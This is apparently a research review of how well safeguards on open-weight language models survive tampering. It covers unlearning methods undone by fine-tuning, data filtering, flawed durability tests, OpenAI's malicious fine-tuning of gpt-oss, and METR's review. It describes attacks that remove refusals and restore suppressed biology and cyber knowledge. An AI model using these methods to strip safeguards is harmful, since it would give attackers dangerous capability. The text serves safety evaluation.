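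- One pruned 15% of the weights.
- Three fine-tuned the model: one on unrelated encyclopedia text, one on biology text using LoRA, and one on biology text with all of the weights free to change.

The measure of knowledge was WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. To rate each method before any attack, the researchers used an unlearning score. With *M* as the original model, *M*′ as the unlearned one, *S*_bio as accuracy on WMDP-Bio and *S*_gen as an average of three general tests, the score is:

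*U* = [(*S*_bio(*M*) − *S*_bio(*M*′)) − (*S*_gen(*M*) − *S*_gen(*M*′))] / (*S*_bio(*M*) − 0.25)

A perfect method, which lowers biology accuracy to the level of guessing without reducing accuracy elsewhere, scores 1. RR scores 0.96 (0.43 / 0.45), since it lowered biology accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and the general average by only about 0.01.

The table shows biology accuracy for the best version from each method.

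| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
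| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |

The best input attack raised accuracy by between 1 and 14 points. The best tampering attack raised it by at least 31 points for every method except TAR, which had damaged the model so badly that it could barely hold a conversation. The gap was widest for GradDiff and RR. With RR, the best input attack raised accuracy by 2 points and the best tampering attack by 40.

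The paper reports that fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 16 steps, using no more than 128 examples. Its list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps on 400 examples, so "a few dozen steps" is a safer summary. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because a single step on 64 passages of harmless biology text raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Fine-tuning also takes little compute, needing a few dozen passes through the model at most, while the two gradient-based searches for inputs took thousands.

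### How well tampering predicts attacks on the input

Che and colleagues also asked whether testers could use tampering to anticipate input attacks that nobody has tried yet, which would make it useful for closed models as well. Fine-tuning usually gave a cautious estimate of what input attacks could recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five input attacks. AISI staff then ran a private input attack that the defences' developers had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

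A cautious estimate can still be a poor guide to which models are weakest. Milder forms of tampering were a better guide. Models that were vulnerable to altered activations, pruning or fine-tuning on unrelated text also tended to be vulnerable to input attacks. The relationship was weaker for AISI's private attack, though it held for pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text.

The researchers tested whether tampering attacks help predict how well the worst input attack works on models from an unlearning method whose models they had not used to make the predictions. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when they predicted from four input attacks and 0.83 when the four included tampering, which is a modest gain. Including tampering did not consistently improve predictions for the average input attack.

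These figures warrant caution. All 65 models came from one small Llama model, and they are far from independent, since they include eight snapshots of each method's training. Success at recovering WMDP-Bio knowledge also did little to predict results on a separate AISI biology test.

The evidence on refusals is even weaker. On nine Llama models, eight of which had training to refuse harmful requests, the researchers found no clear correlation between the results of tampering and those of the five input attacks. Fine-tuning again usually beat those five, but it did not usually beat a private attack from the company Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. A fine-tuning score is therefore not a guaranteed upper limit on what prompting can achieve.

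### Restoring a hidden ability or teaching a new one

As in tests of a closed model, a higher score after fine-tuning may mean that the training restored hidden knowledge or that it taught the model something new. An attacker with the weights could do either, so both kinds of gain count in a test for release. But teaching the model something new requires text that contains it, and an attacker who already has that text needs the model less.

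Testers can often tell whether training restored knowledge or added it by looking at the training text. The single training step on harmless biology text restored knowledge, because the model could hardly have learned the hazardous material from 64 passages that didn't contain it. The longer runs on hazardous text are harder to interpret because some of that text may be relevant to the test questions, but training on a few hundred passages probably restored much more knowledge than it added.

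Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored what two unlearning methods had suppressed. Rephrasing the questions or showing the model five worked examples could also increase accuracy more than tenfold, so in some cases suppressed knowledge could be recovered without changing the weights.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish removing knowledge from hiding it. They divide the facts the model was meant to forget into two groups, fine-tune it on one group and ask about the other. The second group can't be guessed from the first, so any correct answers must come from knowledge still in the weights. This recovered 88% of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. They also warn against the common shortcut of teaching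 a model new facts by fine-tuning and then testing whether those facts can be removed. Knowledge from pretraining may be harder to remove, so the shortcut can make an unlearning method look better than it is.

A score can also rise because the model has learned to exploit the test's format. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP-Bio. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868 questions. They also used a second format in which the model never sees the options side by side. If accuracy rises in one format and stays flat in the other, testers should suspect that the model is exploiting the format.

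### Whether filtering the training data lasts longer

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents, which took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics than the unfiltered one and did about as well on general tests.

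The researchers then tested whether the models could be taught the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter was meant to remove. The filtered models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, the rerouting method that had the best unlearning score in the Llama tests. That contrast is good evidence that the filtered models really lacked the knowledge.

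Ten thousand steps of retraining is less impressive than it sounds, since researchers from AISI and elsewhere estimate that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more, but they expect the main obstacle to be getting suitable training text. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and a dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. Getting the text may well be the main obstacle for the first attacker, but not for later ones if the first shares the text or the retrained model.

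#### When the user supplies the information

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested filtered models with and without the abstracts. The models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using it, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text. Anyone with the weights can do both, so testers should score the fine-tuned model with documents and a search tool available.

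The researchers reply that a person who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. That is a fair point about looking up single facts, but a weaker one about a novice who can't follow the paper they found or who needs to combine ten papers into a plan. Human experts search their own field better than novices do. Casper and colleagues suggest that models may also search better in fields they know, in which case filtering would still help somewhat, but they know of no direct test in large models.

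Filtering seems to work for precise scientific knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but it has done less to prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, which don't depend on particular facts. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so it remains unclear whether a developer could filter out what helps attackers without losing what helps defenders.

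#### Later experiments

Maiwald and colleagues repeated the experiment with protein models, which biologists use for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will change what a protein does. They trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins hurt performance on them but left performance on other proteins largely intact, and the effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it.

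Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the performance. This cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model, and an attacker could easily find the data because most of the relevant sequences are public. Larger models took more computing to restore, and the 3-billion-parameter model needed at least 30 times as much as a model one-twentieth its size. If that trend continued, the computing required could become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but the researchers trained only one model per setting. They also note a conflict with Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which studied language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Filtering affected larger models more in both papers, but the results differ on whether larger models need a greater share of their original training tokens to recover.

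*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered the pretraining data and also regularly interrupted training with steps that moved the weights up the gradient instead of down, making the model worse at the unwanted subject. It used medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to match an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. That may still be a small amount of fine-tuning, but the result suggests that pretraining can do more to resist such attacks than filtering alone.

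Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of filtering in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They took the published models from *Deep Ignorance* and rewrote their weights in a way that kept each model's answers the same but changed how it responded to further training. After 293 steps of further training, the rewritten filtered model reached 69.3% accuracy on the material it was training on, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model as published. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering once an attacker can rewrite the weights this way.

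Their results are less stark on questions held back from training, where the unfiltered model scored 60.0%, the rewritten filtered model 54.0% and the filtered model as published 45.3%. The rewriting removed more than half of the gap. It left 6 points, but that remainder is uncertain because there were only three runs of each model. The runs were also short, so they don't show what would happen over 10,000 steps. Filtering seems to help, but less than the original tests suggested.

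The same paper uses a small example to show that a model with no knowledge of a task can still learn it quickly. Take a model with a single weight *a* and output *ax*, where *x* is either 1 or −1 and the right answer is always *x*. If *a* = 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The loss is ½(*a* − 1)², so the gradient at *a* = 0 is −1. One step with learning rate η = 1 gives *a* = 0 − (1 × −1) = 1, and the model is now always right. Real models are much more complicated, but a developer still can't infer from a chance-level score that relearning would take long, so testers have to try retraining the model.

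### How durability tests mislead

Claims that safeguards are durable have often failed when other researchers tested them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2025) presented TAR as a defence that attackers could not remove even with hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined such defences, including TAR and RepNoise. According to a summary in *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt template or the data was enough to overturn the original conclusions. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim their defences resist thousands of examples or more, while other researchers' tests have found resistance to at most several hundred steps.

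One cause of unreliable test results is a narrow choice of attacks. A defence trained against one kind of fine-tuning may fail against another, and results from one model family may not hold for the next. *TamperBench* tested 21 open-weight models against nine tampering attacks, and current defences largely failed. Ordinary chat models and their base models differed in how well they resisted, but the difference ran in opposite directions in Llama 3 and Qwen3. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that users who run a model themselves can also manipulate its prompts or hidden states, which requires no training and far fewer resources than fine-tuning.

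A random seed sets the order of the examples and other chance details of a training run. Suppose an attack breaks a defence with one seed in four. A tester who tries a single seed has a 75% chance of reporting that the defence held, while an attacker who tries ten has a 94% chance of breaking it. Averaging over seeds also understates the danger, because the attacker keeps the best run. Testers should report the best run alongside the average.

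Perhaps the easiest mistake is to stop fine-tuning too soon. Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker continues. They applied six defences to four open-weight models and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, for three passes at each of three learning rates. All 72 runs made the model more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, every defended model finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

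One defence did keep harmfulness low on one of the four models throughout. In some other runs, the model became harmful only as it lost general ability, which would make it less useful to an attacker. Testers therefore need to measure general ability at each stage of an attack too. Newer defences may do better. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that its defence, PATCHER, kept its lead over other defences as fine-tuning continued. The paper also tests PATCHER against attackers who adapt to it. Given the record of earlier defences, a developer shouldn't rely on such a result until outsiders have tried to break the defence.

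Testers can check whether an attack ran long enough by doubling its length and seeing whether it succeeds more often, a method from research on attacks against image classifiers and similar systems. If it does, the original attack was too short to measure the model's resistance. For a release decision, testers should plot the model's score on dangerous-capability tests against the money spent on the attack, up to the assumed attacker's budget. A finding that the model resists 1,000 steps is of little use to a decision-maker who doesn't know that the next 9,000 might cost less than $50.

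Qi and colleagues advise researchers to limit their claims to well-defined threat models. Others can check a claim such as "The model stayed below the threshold under these five attacks, with ten seeds each and $10,000 of computing," but not one as broad as "The model is tamper-resistant."

### Audits with full access

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists two techniques among the most important for open-weight models: curating the training data to reduce risk, and full-access audits to measure it. In these audits, testers get the weights before the public does and can modify the model however they like. The institute argues that auditors who can only send inputs cannot assess what modified versions could do. It considers a worst-case evaluation with adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step before any open-weight release. It describes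 its ratings of the techniques as its researchers' best guesses.

Developers of open-weight models seldom report testing them with the safeguards removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that leading open-weight developers had done so thoroughly. OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model Casper and colleagues know of that has published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release.

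One objection to giving auditors full access is that they might leak the weights. This is a serious worry for a closed model, but much less so for one the developer plans to publish within weeks. A leak would still matter if the audit led the developer to cancel the release, so auditors should work on the developer's machines or under similar security.

A bigger problem is that auditors can't afford to try every combination of method, data, learning rate and seed, and nobody yet knows which combinations are redundant. In the Llama experiments, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked across the models, which suggests that a few attacks of different kinds could reveal most of what a long list would. Fine-tuning on hazardous text behaved differently from the other attacks, so an audit should always include it. However, these patterns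 come from one small model, and auditors of a much larger one should check that they hold before dropping any kind of attack.

For a model with filtered training data, auditors need both the weights and information about what the filter removed. They would train the model on the removed text to test how easily an attacker could restore the knowledge. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading developers have said that they filter harmful content, but as of August 2025 none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. As a precaution, the researchers did not publish the text they had removed from their own training data. A developer could also keep its removed text private while showing it to auditors in confidence.

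## The gpt-oss evaluation step by step

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. According to the think tank CFG, OpenAI had delayed the release in July to do more safety testing. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters, but OpenAI stored most of them compactly enough for it to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip. An attacker can therefore run it far more cheaply than a model like K3.

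OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, as released, stayed below the High threshold in all three areas that OpenAI tracks. But anyone with the weights could change the model, so OpenAI also trained and tested its own dangerous versions. It wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model up to the High threshold, and whether the release would go well beyond existing open-weight models in biology. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

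OpenAI's researchers applied the extra training only to biology and cybersecurity. In the third area, AI that speeds up AI research, they judged the model too far below High capability for extra training to make up the difference, so they tested only the released version and one without refusals. They concentrated on gpt-oss-120b because it is the more capable of the two models.

### The assumed attacker

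Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker who knows machine learning, has strong reinforcement learning infrastructure, can collect data on the dangerous subject and can spend seven figures in dollars on computing. This attacker can retrain gpt-oss extensively but can't build a comparable model from scratch. That is close to the default suggested earlier, the strongest attacker who could not soon build such a model themselves.

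Retraining gpt-oss-120b and building it have similar computing costs. OpenAI needed 2.1 million hours on H100 chips to train the model, which would cost $4.2 million if each chip rents for $2 an hour. Retraining also costs a seven-figure sum. The assumption that this attacker can't build such a model therefore depends more on their limited expertise than on the price of a single training run.

OpenAI gave its imagined attacker some advantages that a real one would probably lack. OpenAI used the training software it had developed for its own reasoning models, and assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. If OpenAI did the training well and this attacker still can't reach the High threshold, a weaker one shouldn't be able to either.

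### Training against refusals and for skill

The first kind of training rewards the model for complying with unsafe requests. OpenAI found that it reduced refusals to near 0% without lowering scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions.

The second kind raises the model's skill in one subject. For biology, OpenAI trained the model to browse the web as it reasoned and gave it biology questions, with extra practice at finding errors in laboratory protocols, its weakest area. For cybersecurity, OpenAI used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles solved by breaking into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line and a browser.

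OpenAI blocked websites with published solutions to the public challenges, as well as pages that contained the hidden text, so that the model couldn't look up the answers while browsing. It saw no cheating through the browser. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges out of training and reserved them for the final test. It used a separate public set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training.

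### Results in biology

Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High in both areas. If the retrained gpt-oss scores below o3, it should be below High too. For biology, they used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what an attacker could get from it with jailbreaks. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

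| Internal test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on making a biological weapon | About 20% | Above | Below | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | Below | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
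| Errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

On the long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model did better than the experts. A tester who relied on the released model's score would have badly underestimated what the model could do once retrained.

The one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge is too small to mean much. In the model card, OpenAI ranks o3 first on that test as well. The discrepancy may arise because the card covers the release version of gpt-oss, whereas Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final one.

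SecureBio supplied four more tests, covering dangerous pathogens, basic laboratory methods, virology troubleshooting and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI notes that the software used to give R1-0528 a browser added some uncertainty to that comparison. SecureBio's wider assessment, which also included attempts by people to get dangerous help from the model, found gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3.

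Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include. OpenAI ran its own comparison and found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss, so its conclusion about existing open-weight models depended partly on models released during the testing. If the testing had finished a few weeks earlier, the same gpt-oss scores would have looked like more of an advance.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available. They describe the net new harm as "limited" in a later version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, for the 2026 ICLR conference.

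### Results in cybersecurity

Retraining helped even less in cybersecurity. On the professional-level challenges, the retrained model did slightly better than the released one, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the retrained model scored 3 percentage points lower than o3.

OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty, and every model scored 0% on all of them without hints. Wallace and colleagues report some success with hints, but the model card reports none. The scores without hints are clearly discouraging for an attacker who wanted the model to work alone, but they can't show whether the retraining helped. A model that went from completing none of the steps to completing half of them would still score zero. To detect that progress, testers would need to give credit for each step.

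Wallace and colleagues tried other ways to raise the cybersecurity scores. They trained the model on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, and they had gpt-oss propose several next steps at each point and choose the best. They report that none of these methods added more than four percentage points or would have brought the model up to o3's level. In biology, having many copies of the model vote on each answer didn't help.

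They also estimated what an attacker could achieve by trying again and again. Earlier examples treated attempts as independent, but a model that fails a task once often fails the next time for the same reason. Wallace and colleagues allow for this by combining the chance of success per attempt, *p*, with a second number, α:

share solved after *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

The attempts are independent if α = 1, and each further attempt adds less if α is below 1. Suppose *p* is 5% and the attacker makes 100 attempts. The chance of success is over 99% if α is 1, but if α is 0.5, the 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones and the chance falls to 40%.

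They fitted this curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-resourced attacker searching a private copy of some software for flaws could make that many attempts. In a live network, defenders would probably notice an intruder long before the 367th attempt. The estimate is rough because it extends the curve far beyond the number of attempts in the tests.

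### How much came from refusals, browsing and new skill

To find out what caused an improvement, a tester needs a score at each stage. Let *S*₀ be the released model's score without a browser, *S*₁ its score after training against refusals, *S*₂ its score once it also has a browser, and *S*₃ its score after training in the subject. The total gain is then:

*S*₃ − *S*₀ = (*S*₁ − *S*₀) + (*S*₂ − *S*₁) + (*S*₃ − *S*₂)

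The first bracket is the gain from removing refusals, the second is the gain from browsing, and the third is the gain from new skill. OpenAI's experiment doesn't separate the last two perfectly, because the biology training also taught the model to browse better.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. On the long-form questions, refusals had hidden nearly all of what the model could do. On the protocol questions, the released model hardly refused, so any gain had to come from browsing or greater skill. Even with targeted training, the model still scored below the experts on these questions.

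Neither refusals nor browsing made much difference in cybersecurity. The released model never refused the cybersecurity tasks. The retrained one didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing gave it useful information only 4% of the time. It mostly failed because it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early, not because it lacked hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on the general skills needed to avoid such mistakes, so a few hundred more challenges did little to improve those skills.

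These results suggest that, in biology, an attacker with little money could get much of what the attacker with a seven-figure budget got. CFG reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals have appeared since its release, and anyone can download one. OpenAI also published basic software for connecting the model to a browser.

Teaching gpt-oss new skills raised its scores only slightly, but this may not hold for other models. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with reinforcement learning, which left an attacker less to add. A developer that releases a less thoroughly trained model should expect fine-tuning to raise its scores more.

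### A comparison with unfiltered training data

OpenAI had tried to limit what gpt-oss learned about dangerous biology by filtering harmful material out of the pretraining data and cutting several biology datasets to about half their usual share. To see whether this had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that scored similarly on general tests but whose biology data OpenAI hadn't reduced in the same way. They gave o4-mini the same training against refusals as gpt-oss.

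In biology, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini. It should have done worse if the reduction had worked, so Wallace and colleagues conclude that the reduction had little effect. They suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little by restoring the missing data.

The first conclusion is reasonable, but it applies to halving the data and not necessarily to stricter filters. Removing half the papers on a subject may still leave several mentions of every important fact in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything on their chosen topics and found a large effect.

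The second conclusion is weaker. The two models differ in other ways that could have hidden an effect, and the comparison doesn't show what an attacker would gain from the documents that OpenAI removed completely. Wallace and colleagues list further pretraining on those documents among the methods that might have raised the scores. They didn't retrain gpt-oss on the missing text, which would have tested this directly.

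### What the test could not show

OpenAI didn't retrain the rival open-weight models. According to the online version of the model card, OpenAI used jailbreak prompts to get long-form answers from Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1, which had no browser on that test. Given the same treatment as gpt-oss, they would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss's lead on some tests would have shrunk or disappeared. The comparison is therefore cautious, since it is more likely to exaggerate what gpt-oss adds than to understate it.

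Other weaknesses could have hidden a danger. The training dataset was fairly small and covered some skills much better than others. It included plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of unknown flaws in real software. The scaffolds were also simple, offering little beyond a browser or a command line. Wallace and colleagues cite research in which agents did better when the scaffold helped them keep track of their progress and delegate tasks. An attacker with such a scaffold might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

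The fact that gpt-oss is behind o3 is reassuring only as long as o3, with the best methods available at the time, is below the High threshold. A better scaffold would probably help both models, so gpt-oss might stay behind o3, but the threshold is meant to describe a fixed level of dangerous ability and doesn't rise when scaffolds improve.

Most of the tests are also harmless stand-ins for steps in a real attack, and some of the margins of error are several points wide. The results are much weaker evidence for any exact ranking of the open-weight models than for the claim that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than o3.

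### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to check its method. METR saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and records of tests on a retrained o4-mini. OpenAI wanted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, either for drawing out dangerous abilities or for adding tests. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

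METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent:

- Check the results on ProtocolQA for errors.
- Train the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA.
- Show how scores change with more computation per answer.
- State what money, skill and data a low-resource attacker would have.
- Report refusals before and after the training, separately from failures of ability.
- Publish clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached High.

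ProtocolQA mattered so much because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. A retrained gpt-oss that did well on it could have reached the threshold. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. OpenAI also added practice at finding protocol errors after METR gave advice on the training data.

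METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting 9 of the 17 recommendations, but METR's table adds up to 8: five of seven on drawing out abilities, two of six on extra tests, none of one on safeguards, and one of three requests for other information. The difference may come from the request for clear criteria, which METR counts as only partly addressed. The model card gives different totals because it covers all the outside reviewers. In it, OpenAI reports acting on 11 of 22 recommendations, including 9 of 12 urgent ones, so these 9 may not be the same 9 that METR mentions.

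One of the urgent recommendations OpenAI declined concerned attackers who use two models together. A reviewer wanted a combined score showing how far an open model could fill in where a closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models seldom refuse its harmless stand-in questions, so the score would reveal little. That is a fair reason not to calculate it on those questions, but the risk remains unmeasured, because an attacker would need the open model for the requests that the stand-ins avoid.

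#### The unpublished thresholds

METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

On the tacit-knowledge test, all the models beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat 80%, the score for the experts' most common answers. Whether a model has reached expert level therefore depends on which figure OpenAI uses. Outsiders can follow OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss is weaker than o3, but they have to trust OpenAI's claim that o3 is below the High threshold.

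METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. According to METR, the only material edit from this review removed a reference to differences between the draft and published papers, and METR's conclusions did not change. Such an agreement is probably necessary to see unpublished training data, but it meant that the company under review could ask for changes.

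#### Actors with more resources

OpenAI's threat model limited the attacker's resources, so METR had no mandate to assess the risk that an attacker would use a version of gpt-oss that someone with more resources had retrained. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model on a large scale for its own work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could then download a model with far more biological skill than the one OpenAI tested.

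This seems like a serious gap. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that training a model for ordinary science could also give it harmful skills, yet they set the budget by what a malicious actor could spend. A developer could partly address this by estimating how much more harmful skill a well-funded company's training would add, and could also watch for powerful retrained versions after release.

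### Later tests in 2026

Thinking Machines, the company behind Tinker, ran a test of this kind before publishing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes fine-tuning both models to comply with harmful requests, then testing them for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity risks. Thinking Machines found no help for attackers beyond what existing open-weight models offer. Four outside organisations also tested the models, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous abilities in the same areas.

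Thinking Machines describes its study as an attempt to draw out worst-case abilities, but the only training it mentions is to suppress refusals. It doesn't mention training the models to be better at biology or hacking, which was the second part of OpenAI's method. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) refers to "refusal-suppressed variants" but gives no scores for them, so readers can't see how close the variants came to other models or how much difference removing refusals made. Leaving out the skill training might matter little if Inkling behaves like gpt-oss, but nobody can know that without trying it.

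Inkling, the model that Thinking Machines tested, is also much stronger than gpt-oss. It has 975 billion parameters and scored 29.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, while gpt-oss-120b had scored 14.9% without tools. Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, two of the open-weight rivals in the card, scored 35.9% and 40.1%. The standard "no worse than existing open-weight models" therefore allowed a far more capable model in July 2026 than in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of releases could reach High this way even if each added little.

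Meta left out malicious fine-tuning when it assessed Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter programming model with published weights. Its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that Meta assumed an attacker who is not an expert in developing language models, and that it intends to explore such fine-tuning in future. Meta took some care over prompts and repeated attempts. The model solved 10 of Cybench's 40 challenges within ten attempts each, compared with 7 to 11 for three other open-weight models, and broke into none of ten practice machines. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks.

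The report is dated May 2026, but all three comparison models came out in 2025. Newer open-weight models would have raised the baseline for measuring added risk, so using older ones doesn't weaken Meta's conclusion.

The assumption about the attacker is harder to defend, since even a novice can download a version without refusals. Meta noticed that models sometimes described how to solve a challenge in general terms without carrying out the steps, and suggested that safety training might be why. It saw several such answers from gpt-oss-120b, which solved none of the hardest Cybench challenges. Testing a version of Code World Model without refusals would have been realistic even for the attacker Meta had in mind, and would have shown whether the low scores reflected a lack of skill or a reluctance to act.

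## Linking the test method to the release decision

OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss was in line with a rule in its Preparedness Framework, published less than four months earlier, in April 2025. Under this rule, testers try to approximate everything the assumed adversary could get out of a model, using the strongest available settings and scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI adds that they should tailor these methods to "the level of expected access", for example by fine-tuning a model if the company will release its weights.

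METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists thorough elicitation among the commitments that most companies' safety policies share. The policies differ in how clearly they connect elicitation to access to the model.

### What the policies say about access

OpenAI's rule leaves testers to work out which tests suit every other kind of access, including a fine-tuning service. But under the framework, OpenAI must reassess a released model if enabling fine-tuning or publishing the weights means that earlier reports on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply.

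That condition makes sense. If testers had already fine-tuned the weights without restriction, their capability results would still hold when the weights were released, and only the safeguards would need to be reassessed. But the condition also makes it easier for a company in a hurry to argue that its old tests are good enough. In unclear cases, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, decides whether the framework applies.

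OpenAI was preparing a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 and may change these provisions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* links the rewrite to models approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. In September, OpenAI was still applying the existing version to Astra.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It commits OpenAI to choosing safeguards that suit a model's "release and distribution strategy", but its section on assessing risk doesn't require elicitation to suit that strategy too. This matters little while the Preparedness Framework also remains in force, but it would matter if the rewrite dropped the sentence on access.

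Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has no general rule on how hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities, known as elicitation, or how to match their methods to an attacker's access. The first version, from 2023, did set figures for effort, such as spending 1% of compute on elicitation. In 2024, Anthropic replaced these with a requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries, because specific methods can go out of date. The Future of Life Institute (2025) still listed elicitation under attacker scenarios as part of Anthropic's full evaluation. Anthropic then rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

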